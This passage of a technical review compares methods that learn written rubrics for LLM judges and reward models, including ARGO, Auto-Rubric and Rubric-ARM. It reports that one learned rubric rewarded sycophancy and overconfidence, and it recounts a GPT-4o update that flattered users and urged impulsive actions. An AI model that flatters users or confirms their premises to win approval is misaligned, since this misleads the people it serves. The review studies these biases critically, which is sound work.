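| 0.40 | 0.335 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.429 | yes |

The last rubric leads the judge to the reward model's choice but still does worst on the training objective, because the judge is far too confident in that choice. Sodhi and colleagues report accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge and the reward model choose the same answer. A rubric that only made the judge less overconfident would therefore improve the training objective without changing accuracy.

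The ARGO paper doesn't explain how a judge that reasons in words arrives at a probability. Running the judge several times and counting its verdicts would work if the counts were smoothed. Without smoothing, five votes out of five for A would give q = 1 and an infinite divergence.

### The four steps of an iteration

Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy, which here is the rubric writer, samples several candidate rubrics. Its instructions allow any criteria relevant to the problem, and a typical candidate has criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
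2. The judge applies each candidate to a set of training pairs, and the training code combines the agreement on all the pairs into one score per rubric.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the higher-scoring rubrics more likely.
4. ARGO reviews the round's attempts and rewrites the policy's prompt to include feedback on what worked and what didn't.

The method learns through both the policy's weights and its prompt. The update in step 3 changes the weights gradually over hundreds of rounds, while a new prompt can immediately include a specific lesson, for example that a cap on long answers lowered agreement. Sodhi and colleagues saw accuracy improve over the training steps and also between versions of the prompt within a step. They report no run with only weight updates or only prompt changes, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement needed reinforcement learning.

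Step 2 takes the most compute. With 16 candidates and 500 pairs (I made up both numbers because the post gives neither), a round would take 8,000 judge calls, and 1,000 rounds would take eight million. Once the rounds are finished, the same rubric is used for every prompt in the domain, whereas ARCANE's manager writes a new one for each task.

### What the two rubrics rewarded

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on reward models for two groups of people. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consists of experts who know OpenAI's policies better.

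In the published part of the rubric for A, relevance comes first, followed by concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names, which are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy and sound reasoning come fourth. The rubric for B begins with an answer that fits the request and adds little to it, then factual and technical integrity, then exact compliance with instructions. It also has criteria for natural language, safety and consistency with the user's earlier wishes. The two sets of preferences conflict most clearly where a model has to choose between sounding helpful and being careful:

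| Situation | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| The request is unclear | Lower scores for refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | One targeted question beats a half-answer |
| The model lacks reliable details | Lower scores for too much caution | A short refusal beats an invented story |
| The model could add options or tips | Credit for unrequested suggestions | Lower scores if they overshadow the request |
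| The user has stated a view | Credit for accepting the premise and confirming it confidently | Lower scores for excessive validation |

Sodhi and colleagues describe the pattern in A as performative helpfulness with mild sycophancy, and the pattern in B as directness and factual discipline. They worry that a model trained on A's reward would confidently produce whatever the user asked for, with errors that only a careful reader would notice.

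In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one likely contributor. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before the launch, and a rubric like the one for A might have led someone to write one. The rubric alone could not have predicted the outcome, because ARGO examines one reward model at a time, and OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, combined to make the model sycophantic.

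Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups saw different prompts and answers, which weakens the comparison between A and B. If the experts' prompts contained more requests for a strict format, the rubric for B would probably include more about format even if both groups had the same preferences. Scoring one shared set of pairs with both reward models, and running ARGO on each set of scores, would remove much of this problem.

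### Criteria that may explain nothing

ARGO gives each rubric a single score, so a criterion unrelated to what the reward model responds to can stay in a high-scoring rubric if the other criteria are good enough.

The web-page experiment contains a likely example. Sodhi and colleagues took a reward model trained on people's comparisons of how pages looked, and gave it pairs of pages with the same content but different visual presentation. The learned rubric put the most weight on content quality, layout and typography, and less on usability and on whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model scored the page with the stronger layout higher, although its buttons were broken. They sensibly conclude that developers need a separate signal for function, though this is not very surprising because the reward model was trained on judgments of appearance.

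The large weight on content quality is stranger, because two pages with the same content should score alike on it. Unless the judge counts presentation as content, this criterion can hardly affect which page is chosen, so we can learn little about the reward model from its weight.

Some lines in the material for B look like leftovers from single conversations. One lets the model use "pinned" as an obvious metaphor, and another concerns users who have asked for "extreme examples". Because the material is text, a reader can easily spot and delete such lines. It is much harder to spot a criterion that is irrelevant but sounds plausible.

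He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test such explanations by experiment. They take a trait that supposedly explains why one answer outscored another, add it to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, then check whether the lower score rises and the higher score falls. When GPT-4o proposed the traits, only 35–38% passed both checks, depending on the reward model. Traits proposed by smaller models they trained on the results of such tests passed 38–48% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to clumsy rewriting, and a trait that explains one pair of answers is different from a criterion for a whole domain. But the low pass rates are a good reason to treat an ARGO rubric as a list of hypotheses, and Sodhi and colleagues report no test of this kind.

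The hypothesis about population A has outside support. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that sycophancy and overconfidence persist. They also found biases related to answer order and towards particular models' styles, which a rubric writer would be much less likely to put into words. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have language models propose biases and then validate them. ARGO leaves that validation to whoever reads the rubric.

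### Reward-model labels and raw labels

ARGO can also learn directly from users' choices, without a reward model. Sodhi and colleagues tried this on population A. Rubrics trained on the users' choices ended at about 64% accuracy, compared with about 76% for rubrics trained on the reward model's labels. They think the reward model's labels work better because the model smooths out noise in people's preferences.

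This is plausible. Suppose 60 of 100 users would prefer answer A. A dataset with one label per pair has a 40% chance of recording B as the winner, whereas a reward model that has learned from many similar pairs may give A a probability close to 0.60. This smoothing reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that most users share and may even make that bias easier for the rubric writer to pick up.

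However, it is unclear from the appendix which labels these accuracy figures are based on. In the main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs, and the appendix probably uses the same measure. If so, the test favours the rubrics trained on the reward model's labels, and the other rubrics might agree with people just as well or better. Testing both sets of rubrics against both the reward model's labels and human labels would show whether they do.

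A judge can match a reward model much more often than it matches users. Suppose the reward model matches users' choices on 75% of pairs and the judge matches the reward model on 76%. If their errors are independent, the judge matches users on only 63% (0.76 × 0.75 + 0.24 × 0.25). In practice both would tend to get the easy pairs right, so the true figure would be higher. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used principles learned from human labels and correctly predicted about 65% of held-out choices.

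Even if the rubric only has to describe the reward model, 76% leaves about one choice in four unexplained. The biases that are hardest to put into words may well be concentrated in those choices.

### From gates and weights to the judge's discretion

The rubrics for population B changed a great deal during training, and Sodhi and colleagues divide the process into three periods:

| Training steps | How the rubric turned criteria into a score |
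|---|---|
| 0–199 | Gates that capped the score after certain failures |
| 200–599 | Categories with percentage weights, and rules for adjusting them |
| 600–999 | Few gates or weights; the judge combined the criteria |

The early gates were elaborate. For example, an invented citation capped the overall score at 3, and an answer in the wrong language could get at most 4. The rubric also distinguished between falsely claiming to have looked something up, offering to look it up and using old information without saying so. Rules like these magnify a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly decides that a citation is invented, an excellent answer drops to 3 and loses to a mediocre one with a 4.

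Accuracy rose sharply twice, roughly at the transitions between periods, and Sodhi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simpler scoring. Brittle rules may have been lowering accuracy, but the criteria changed at the same time, and nobody tested a late rubric with the gates put back. The judge may also have already agreed closely with the reward model without a rubric, and later rubrics may have interfered less with its judgments. Clifford and colleagues make a similar point about principles in general, that some of the accuracy comes from the judge. Comparing the late rubrics with the same judge and no rubric would show how much the text contributes, but the post describes no such comparison.

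The later rubrics are easier to read, but they contain less of the decision rule. In the middle period, task fulfilment had a weight of 30% and accuracy 20%, so a reader could calculate that an answer two points better on task fulfilment and two points worse on accuracy would win by 0.2 points, with everything else equal. With a late rubric, the reader would have to guess which answer wins. Gunjal and colleagues describe explicit aggregation as the extreme of control and implicit aggregation as the extreme of flexibility. ARGO moved from explicit towards implicit aggregation because its objective rewards only agreement with the reward model, not legibility.

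Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied what judges do in this situation. They gave GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier reasoning model, 200 pairs in which each answer was better on at least one criterion, and showed it every pair in both orders. The rubric didn't say how to trade the criteria off, so it determined no winner. The judge nevertheless picked one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption behind its choice. When the instructions told it to leave such conflicts undecided, it picked no winners at all. (The output format also changed, so the explicit rule may not account for the whole difference.)

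Six smaller judges, tested without extended reasoning, also picked winners where an explicit rule told them not to. Whenever one of them chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer had won on more criteria, although the instructions forbade a majority vote. If ARGO's judge also counts criteria, the number of lines devoted to a value acts as an unstated weight. The rubric for population A has separate but overlapping lines for relevance, deliverables and helpfulness, and only one for accuracy. ARGO's judge does reason before it answers, so it may not count in this way, but we can't tell from the rubric's text. Clifford and colleagues found that a judge and a simple majority vote agreed only 73% of the time when both used the same principles.

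### One rubric per domain, and untested edits

Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that a single rubric can be too coarse for a varied domain. A sales report and a legal document need different things, and a criterion general enough for both may be too vague to help with either. They suggest combining a shared set of criteria with criteria specific to each prompt. People could still inspect the shared set, but someone would also have to check the prompt-specific criteria, which could number in the thousands.

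They also leave open whether editing a rubric would change a trained model as intended. A proper test would remove an unwanted preference from the rubric, train a model against the judge using the edited rubric, and check for the intended change and any new faults. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) list ARGO among the methods for interpreting rewards and note that such work has seldom tried to steer models. They changed trained models predictably by editing the weights of a different rubric.

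ARGO's late rubrics have few weights to edit. A developer who wanted more accurate answers for population A could delete the words that excuse minor inaccuracies, but the judge might still favour a confident list containing a mistake over a cautious, correct paragraph. Testing the edit would also require a model trained against the unedited rubric for comparison, because the judge and the reward model disagree on roughly a quarter of the pairs, and replacing the reward model with the judge could by itself change the trained model's behaviour.

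## Auto-Rubric: learning a rubric by search, without training

Auto-Rubric, which Xie, Huang and colleagues presented in October 2025 and revised in 2026, learns one rubric for general use directly from preference pairs, without changing any model's weights. ARGO, by contrast, needs a reward model to imitate and up to a thousand training steps to produce one rubric for a domain. In Auto-Rubric, a language model writes criteria for individual pairs, tests them and revises them, and a selection step then keeps a small, varied set. With a rubric learned from 70 pairs, an open judge with eight billion parameters did better on one benchmark than a reward model of the same size trained on about 26 million pairs.

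### Two shortcuts around an impossible search

The ideal rubric R* is the set of criteria that makes the recorded preferences most probable when a judge applies it:

R* = argmax Σᵢ log P(the preferred answer in pair i wins | R)

Reward model training has a similar objective, but a reward model consists of numbers, so training can use calculus to find which way to adjust each one. That method doesn't work directly on a rubric's sentences, and there is no practical limit to how many a model could write. Criteria also interact, so the five best individual criteria may not make the best set of five. Even with a fixed list of 100 candidates, there are about 75 million ways to choose five. Testing each set on the 4,626 pairs that Xie and colleagues drew from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, would take about 350 billion judge calls.

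Auto-Rubric therefore keeps the list of candidates finite by considering only criteria that a model wrote to explain particular pairs. It then chooses among them by how much they differ from one another, without measuring the accuracy of each possible set. Measuring variety needs no judge calls but ignores people's preferences, so Auto-Rubric has to remove useless criteria before this stage.

### Writing criteria for one pair

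Xie and colleagues call the first stage local induction. For each pair, Qwen3-32B, an open model, goes through a short loop:

1. It reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and proposes criteria that should rank the answers correctly.
2. It ranks the answers using those criteria.
3. If the ranking contradicts the label, it receives feedback on the failure and writes new criteria, for up to ten iterations.

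On HelpSteer3, the first attempt recovered the label for 86.1% of pairs, and further attempts raised this to 95.8%. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues think GPT-4's labels follow more uniform patterns than people's do.

These percentages are weak evidence that the criteria are good, because the model sees the label when it writes them. If only the preferred answer contains a numbered list, "prefer numbered lists" will pass. Repeated attempts weaken the check further. If ten meaningless criteria each had an independent 50% chance of giving the right order, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time. When a label is wrong, the loop still keeps going until some criterion justifies it.

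*RubricBench* (2026) gives independent reason to be cautious about model-written rubrics. On its 1,147 difficult comparisons, many with misleading surface features, rubrics by even the strongest models did considerably worse than rubrics that experts wrote from the instructions alone.

### Coding rate: a measure of variety

The loop leaves a large pool of criteria, many of which repeat one another. *CDRRM* (2026), a later paper on generating rubrics, describes redundant and overlapping criteria as a general fault of earlier methods. Auto-Rubric deals with this redundancy in a second stage, global compression.

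A separate model first turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar sentences get vectors pointing in similar directions. The coding rate then measures how widely a set of n vectors spreads out:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (nε²))

Each column of E is one embedding, scaled here to length 1, so EᵀE contains the similarity of every pair of criteria. I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how small a difference in meaning counts. For two criteria with similarity c, and ε² set to 0.5 for simplicity, the formula reduces to ½ log(4 − c²).

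| Set of criteria | Coding rate | Gain over one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.549 | – |
| Two near-identical criteria (c = 0.98) | 0.556 | 0.007 |
| Two orthogonal criteria (c = 0) | 0.693 | 0.144 |

Adding the near-copy raises the rate only about 5% as much as adding the unrelated criterion. Selection is greedy, so at each step the algorithm adds whichever candidate raises the rate most, and it never removes a criterion it has already added. Adding a criterion can also lower the rate. For example, a third criterion that duplicated one of the two orthogonal ones would lower it from 0.693 to 0.679, because n in the denominator grows while the set covers nothing new.

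Setting ε² to 0.01 would let more repetition into the rubric, because the same near-copy would then score 21% as high as the unrelated criterion.

Because the formula depends on c², it also treats vectors that point in opposite directions as duplicates. "Keep the answer short" and "give a long answer" would probably have similar embeddings anyway, because they concern the same topic. Either way, the algorithm is likely to keep one and drop the other, although each may have been right for the pair that produced it. A person would combine them into a rule about when to be brief.

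### A hard limit on length

Auto-Rubric processes pairs in batches of ten and stops when the coding rate rises by less than 0.002 for two batches in a row. On HelpSteer3 it stopped after seven batches, so it used 70 pairs. The last 20 pairs added almost nothing new by this measure.

The result is a core set of about 60 criteria in five dimensions, the maximum Xie and colleagues allowed. The rubric they printed condenses this to 20 checks, four per dimension, in around 450 words. Its dimensions are factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, comprehensive coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context. The rubric still has some repetition, with warnings against contradictions under both the first dimension and the last.

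With a hard limit of five dimensions, a rubric can't have a sixth, however much it would improve accuracy. A penalty weight would allow one if the gain in accuracy outweighed the penalty. Developers don't have to set a penalty for each criterion, but they still have to choose the cap and the threshold, neither of which is expressed in terms of accuracy. The cap limits only the number of dimensions, not the text under them. The UltraFeedback rubric also has five dimensions, but it has 25 checks.

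The rubric has no weights, like ARGO's late rubrics, so the judge decides what to do when concise wording (part of clarity) conflicts with sufficient depth (part of comprehensive coverage).

### Accuracy with and without the rubric

RewardBench2 measures how often a judge or reward model picks the best answer, usually out of four. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B as judge, and the average over RewardBench2 and three similar benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is the conventional reward model. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are chatbot benchmarks with standard judge prompts. Inverse Constitutional AI is a predecessor that also learns written principles from preference pairs.

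| Method | RewardBench2 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with five examples in its prompt | 72.57% | 79.32% |
| Judge with the MT-Bench prompt | 73.40% | 81.99% |
| Judge without a rubric | 74.37% | 81.84% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.20% | 81.98% |
| Judge with the Arena-Hard prompt | 78.93% | 82.25% |
| Judge with Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73% | 84.45% |
| Judge with Auto-Rubric | 80.91% | 84.60% |

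The rubric raises the judge's score on RewardBench2 by 6.54 points, while showing the judge examples lowers it slightly. So a written criterion seems to convey a preference better than the example itself. The gain depends little on which pairs are sampled. Xie and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times on different samples, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.38 points.

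Auto-Rubric's advantage over other prompts is less impressive. The Arena-Hard prompt needs no preference pairs from the user, yet it gives most of the same improvement on RewardBench2. With larger judges, it beats Auto-Rubric on that benchmark, by 2.36 points with Qwen3-14B and 0.95 points with Qwen3-32B. Auto-Rubric does better on average because the Arena-Hard prompt sharply lowers accuracy on the original RewardBench.

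Xie and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, with Qwen3-32B as judge:

| Version | RewardBench2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Random selection of criteria | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| One attempt per pair, no revision | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Flat list instead of dimensions with checks | 81.14% | 87.41% |
| Revision without feedback on failures | 81.98% | 85.79% |
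| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |

Criteria chosen at random provide more than half of the gain on RewardBench2, and selecting criteria by coding rate adds another 3.16 points. Feedback on failures adds only 0.29 points on RewardBench2, which is within the variation between runs, but it adds 2.32 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges are swayed by style.

### Coverage, precision and contribution

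Xie and colleagues used three measures to evaluate each dimension of the rubric. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the dimension produces a preference. Precision is how often that preference is correct, and contribution is how much accuracy the rubric loses without that dimension.

| Dimension | Coverage | Precision | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.91% | 62.78% | 4.42 |
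| Compliance with requirements | 85.90% | 59.16% | 3.72 |
| Clarity | 97.92% | 65.07% | 7.09 |
| Comprehensive coverage | 97.16% | 65.92% | 4.78 |
| Narrative and context fidelity | 71.91% | 68.24% | 3.68 |

Measures like these would have helped with ARGO, where a high-scoring rubric could include a criterion that had no effect. Every dimension in this rubric matters, though none scores far above chance by itself.

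Clarity also contributes more than factual accuracy, which is a little worrying. This may reflect what the annotators rewarded, or a judge may detect a clear layout more easily than a false claim. A developer planning to train a model with this rubric would want to know which explanation is right.

The contributions shouldn't be added up, because they total 23.69 points, far more than the whole rubric gains on any of the four benchmarks. Deleting a line can apparently do more harm than never having had it, perhaps because a judge with an incomplete list neglects whatever is missing.

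### 370,000 times less data

Xie and colleagues claim that Auto-Rubric uses about 370,000 times less data than the Skywork model. This is correct for preference pairs (70 versus 26 million), but it leaves out everything the judge learned beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B is about the same size as Qwen3-8B, but the same rubric raised its RewardBench2 score by only 1.56 points, to 45.36%. Most of the gap between that score and Qwen3-8B's 81% comes from the judge rather than the 70 pairs.

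The Skywork model is also easy to beat. On RM-Bench, Qwen3-8B scored 86.90% without a rubric, above the Skywork model's 82.60%. Another reward model in the same series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86.50% on RewardBench2 and averaged 90.93% over the four benchmarks. That average is higher than the best for any judge with Auto-Rubric, 89.30% from the far larger Qwen3-235B, so more data still helps.

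The count also omits the benchmark labels used to choose the rubric writer. Xie and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B after testing rubrics written by three models on RewardBench2 and RM-Bench, two of the benchmarks in their main results. The choice mattered, because with GPT-4o as judge, Qwen3-32B's rubric scored 79.02% on RewardBench2 and GPT-4o's own rubric scored 74.53%.

Using the rubric can take more computation than learning it. Learning takes at most about 1,400 model calls, at two per iteration. The RewardBench2 results rely on a majority vote of ten, so 1,000 comparisons take 10,000 calls, each of which includes written reasoning. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that voting accounts for most of the recurring computation, while learning happens only once. They recommend five to ten votes because further votes add little.

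An expensive judge costs less to use if it labels the data once, before training. Xie and colleagues used their judge to label pairs of answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones and, unlike GRPO, needs no judge calls during training. The disadvantage is that the judge never scores the new kinds of answer the model learns to produce.

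Seventy pairs is still few enough for one person to label in a few days, whereas *OpenRubrics* trains its rubric writer on a large collection of prompts and rubrics. It is less clear that so few pairs can teach a judge a particular group's tastes. Rubrics from human labels and from GPT-4's labels gave Qwen3-8B almost the same score on RewardBench2 (80.91% and 80.54%), and four of their five dimensions are much alike. This suggests the pairs mostly prompt the judge to apply general standards it already has. A stricter test would use two groups who disagree, such as ARGO's populations A and B, and check whether each group's rubric predicts its own choices better than the other's.

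### The extension to images

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to image generation and editing. The judge is a model that reads both pictures and text. It writes five candidate rubrics for each of about 100 preference pairs, and a separate call checks that each candidate recovers the pair's label. About 87% pass on the first try, and the fewer than 4% that still fail after five revisions are discarded. A language model then merges the remaining candidates into one rubric, without a coding-rate step.

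The printed rubric for generated images has ten themes and 40 checks. One theme covers texture and material, another covers fine detail and micro-texture, and both include fur, fabric and skin. The coding rate should remove this kind of repetition. More surprisingly, none of the 40 checks covers whether the picture shows what the prompt requested. The judge sees the prompt and may take it into account, but a person reading the rubric wouldn't know whether it does.

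Rubrics improved agreement with human choices by 1.7 to 6.3 points, depending on the judge and benchmark. On HPDv3, a large set of human choices between generated images, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 76.6% to 78.3%, passing the best trained reward model, which scored 76.9%. GPT-5 and the small Qwen3-VL-8B stayed below that model even with rubrics.

In the same experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B was severely biased towards one position. It agreed with people on 84.5% of pairs in the original order but on only 49.9% with the two images swapped, so the order changed its verdict on at least a third of the pairs. A rubric narrowed this gap only from 34.6 points to 31.6. When Tian and colleagues added human-selected examples with written reasons, the gap fell to 10.3 points and average accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.0%. The examples came from the benchmark's own training data, which probably helped, but the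 improvement is large enough to suggest that a small amount of human explanation helps more than another automatic rubric.

In another experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.8% on HPDv3 with one candidate rubric per pair, 70.2% with five and 74.4% with 20. Tian and colleagues conclude that additional criteria capture further aspects of quality. This is hard to confirm because of the final merging step, where a larger pool may lead to a better rubric without making it longer. But accuracy was still rising at 20 candidates, which is a reason to doubt that a search should end as soon as its criteria stop becoming more varied.

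The last experiment used the judge to train image models. For each prompt, the model produces two images and the judge picks a winner. The winner gets an advantage of +1 and the loser gets −0.1. The judge may consider 40 checks, but training uses only its choice of winner. On GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects appear, the image model FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge using a rubric, and to 0.77 with the same judge without one. For BAGEL, another image model, the rubric accounted for half of the improvement. Its score was 0.82 before training, 0.87 after training without a rubric and 0.92 after training with one.

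## OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM: training a model to write a rubric for each prompt

A general rubric, such as the one Auto-Rubric learns, can require an answer to follow the user's instructions, but it can't include the instructions in a particular prompt, such as a request for fewer than two paragraphs, so the judge has to identify those itself. In *OpenRubrics* (October 2025), a group at four American universities trained a model to imitate a larger model's rubrics and write a new one for each prompt. The group later added reinforcement learning in a system called Rubric-ARM. These rubrics fit their prompts more closely than a general rubric does, but there are too many for anyone to read them all.

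### Hard rules and principles

The group began with preference data for about 35,700 prompts from six public collections. For the science and medical prompts, several small open models wrote answers and two reward models, not people, ranked them, so the rubrics in these fields describe what reward models rank highly.

GPT-4.1-Mini then wrote a rubric for each prompt. It saw the prompt and the answers in order of preference, and its instructions had three steps:

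1. List the prompt's explicit demands, which become hard rules.
2. Note what makes the preferred answer better.
3. Restate each difference as a general principle, without names, numbers or facts from the topic.

One prompt is a request for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both are negative, so the hard rule barely separates them. The principles do separate them, because they require the answer to keep the original's intent and main components.

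The third step stops GPT-4.1-Mini from copying details that another good answer might not share. It also excludes criteria that may be the most useful in a factual field. For example, a rubric for "Why does ice float?" could require accuracy but couldn't mention density.

Next, a judge compared the answers using each rubric, and the group discarded rubrics that led to the wrong choice. (The main text describes one model as both rubric writer and judge, while the appendix lists Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge.) When a prompt had more than two answers, a rubric passed if the judge got at least half of the pairs right, and the group then kept only the correctly judged pairs. This test is lenient, because four answers make six pairs, and random guessing would get at least three right 66% of the time. Passing also doesn't show that the rubric helped, since the judge might have chosen correctly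 without it.

### Learning by imitation

OpenRubrics fine-tunes two copies of Qwen3-8B on this material, one to write rubrics and one to judge, and calls the pair Rubric-RM. Unlike GPT-4.1-Mini, which also saw the answers, the rubric writer sees only the prompt, so it has to predict what will separate good answers from bad ones. The judge identifies the most important objective criterion, such as a length limit, then checks both answers against all the criteria, which are unweighted, and picks a winner.

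In one test, the prompt asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two reward models chose the longer answer, which broke the limit. Rubric-RM's rubric included the limit as a hard rule, and its judge chose correctly.

The table shows average scores over ten tests from eight benchmarks.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B as writer and judge | 57.7 |
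| RM-R1, the best earlier 7B reward model | 61.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite without a rubric | 64.9 |
| Rubric-RM, 4B | 68.4 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B | 70.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with GPT-4.1-Mini's rubrics | 71.3 |
| Rubric-RM, 8B, majority of five votes | 73.0 |

The "8.4%" improvement in the abstract is the 8.4-point difference between 70.1 and 61.7. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 12.4 points, but this includes the effect of training the judge. The group did not report a judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics, so it is unclear how much the rubrics contributed.

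The two Gemini rows are a cleaner comparison because only the rubric differs. The rubric added 6.4 points on average, with by far the largest gain on RewardBench2's test of precise instructions, from 13.2 to 42.5. It added about one point on HelpSteer3 and the chat part of RM-Bench, and lowered the score on RewardBench's easier chat questions by ten points. A rubric written for the prompt seems to help mainly when the prompt contains explicit demands that a judge might overlook.

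On medical pairs from HealthBench, using a rubric lowered Gemini's score from 73.5 to 69.9. The ban on facts may be the reason, since the best model-written rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments drew on reference answers, which supply the facts.

The rubrics are also longer than they need to be. Most have at least seven criteria. *CDRRM* deleted a few criteria at random from each rubric and retrained the judge, and the judge's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. Either the remaining criteria covered the same ground or the judge wasn't relying much on any of the criteria. Either way, a person who reads the whole rubric can't tell which criteria mattered.

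Rubric-RM took 131 seconds to judge 100 prompts from RewardBench2. Other 7B reward models that reason at length took 170 to 260 seconds, and a faster one, JudgeLRM, took 26. The rubric depends only on the prompt, so developers can store and reuse it for every answer to that prompt.

The group also used Rubric-RM to label pairs for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This raised the model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about format, from 77.3 to 79.5. Using labels from a Skywork reward model instead lowered the score from 77.3 to 76.0.

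### Training the writer and judge in turn

Imitation teaches the writer to produce rubrics like GPT-4.1-Mini's, whether or not they help the judge that will use them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, an ICML paper, rewarded both models for correct verdicts instead. Rubric-ARM starts with supervised training like Rubric-RM's and then alternates between two phases of GRPO:

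1. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per preference pair. The judge assesses the pair seven times, and each assessment earns a reward for matching the label and another for its format, which requires an explanation for every criterion and an overall justification.
2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces six rubrics per prompt, the judge applies each one once, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

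The cycle runs three times, each time on a new part of the *OpenRubrics* data.

Suppose four of the six rubrics lead to the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each successful rubric has an advantage of +0.71 and each failed one has −1.41. If the judge would choose correctly with any rubric, all six get a reward of 1 and the advantages are zero. The writer therefore learns only from pairs where the rubric can change the verdict. But the four successful rubrics get the same advantage, even if one succeeded because of a criterion unrelated to why people preferred the answer.

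Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on the same ten tests, or 76.2 with five votes, compared with Rubric-RM's 70.1. The best 32B reward model in the comparison scored 74.0, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 78.5. On a creative writing benchmark that neither had trained on, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2 and Rubric-RM 60.3. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the two answers during training, which probably helped make the judge less sensitive to position. Rubric-ARM's scores varied by an average of 1.3 points between orderings, compared with 2.5 for Rubric-RM and 22.1 for the reasoning reward model RRM-7B.

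Rubric-ARM is also faster. It judged 100 prompts in 33.5 seconds, while Rubric-RM took 105 seconds in the new measurement. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter rubrics, although no part of the reward penalises length. The token limits in training may have encouraged shorter rubrics. The rubric writer was limited to 512 tokens and the judge to 1,024, and a judge that has to discuss every criterion of a long rubric could run out of tokens before reaching its verdict.

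The judge only compares pairs, so online training needs a reference answer to compare each new answer with. Xu and colleagues had the policy produce this reference by always choosing the most likely token, then had the judge compare each sampled answer with it in both orders. A sampled answer received a reward of 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for winning neither. After GRPO training with these rewards, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on seven measures of instruction following and chat quality rose from 46.8 to 55.4. With rewards from RM-R1 instead, it rose to 52.3.

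### Why the judge goes first

If both models learned at the same time, each would have to adapt to changes in the other, and a rubric that worked with the judge before an update might fail after it. Xu and colleagues support their schedule by calculating how noisy each model's updates are. Let p be the probability that the judge is right with a given rubric, and let u be the gradient of the log-probability of a model's output, which gives the direction of the update.

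Judge, with the rubric fixed: p(1 − p)‖u_judge‖²

Writer, with the judge fixed: E[p(1 − p)‖u_writer‖²] + Var(p × u_writer)

The p(1 − p) terms come from randomness in the judge's verdict. The writer has an additional term because it samples different rubrics, which move its weights in different directions and succeed at different rates. Xu and colleagues conclude that the writer's updates are noisier early in training, so the judge should become reliable first.

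The proof assumes that the writer's gradient isn't much smaller than the judge's. If the additional term is a fifth as large as the average of p²‖u_writer‖² and p is 0.7, the writer's gradient has to be at least 83% as large as the judge's. This is plausible for two models of the same size that write texts of similar length, but the paper gives no measurements. The calculation also omits GRPO's subtraction of the group mean, which exists to reduce this kind of noise. More importantly, the proof compares the writer's updates with the judge's, so it is an argument about which model to train first and doesn't show that alternating is better than training both at once.

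The average score fell from 74.8 to 72.4 when that order was reversed and the writer was trained first, and to 72.6 when the format reward was removed. Most of each drop comes from RewardBench2's test of precise instruction following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4 and 25.6, respectively. Over the other nine tests, the average drops are only 0.8 and 0.6 points, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. It also doesn't include an experiment that trains both models at once, so the main reason for alternating remains untested.

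### Rubrics that mislead the judge

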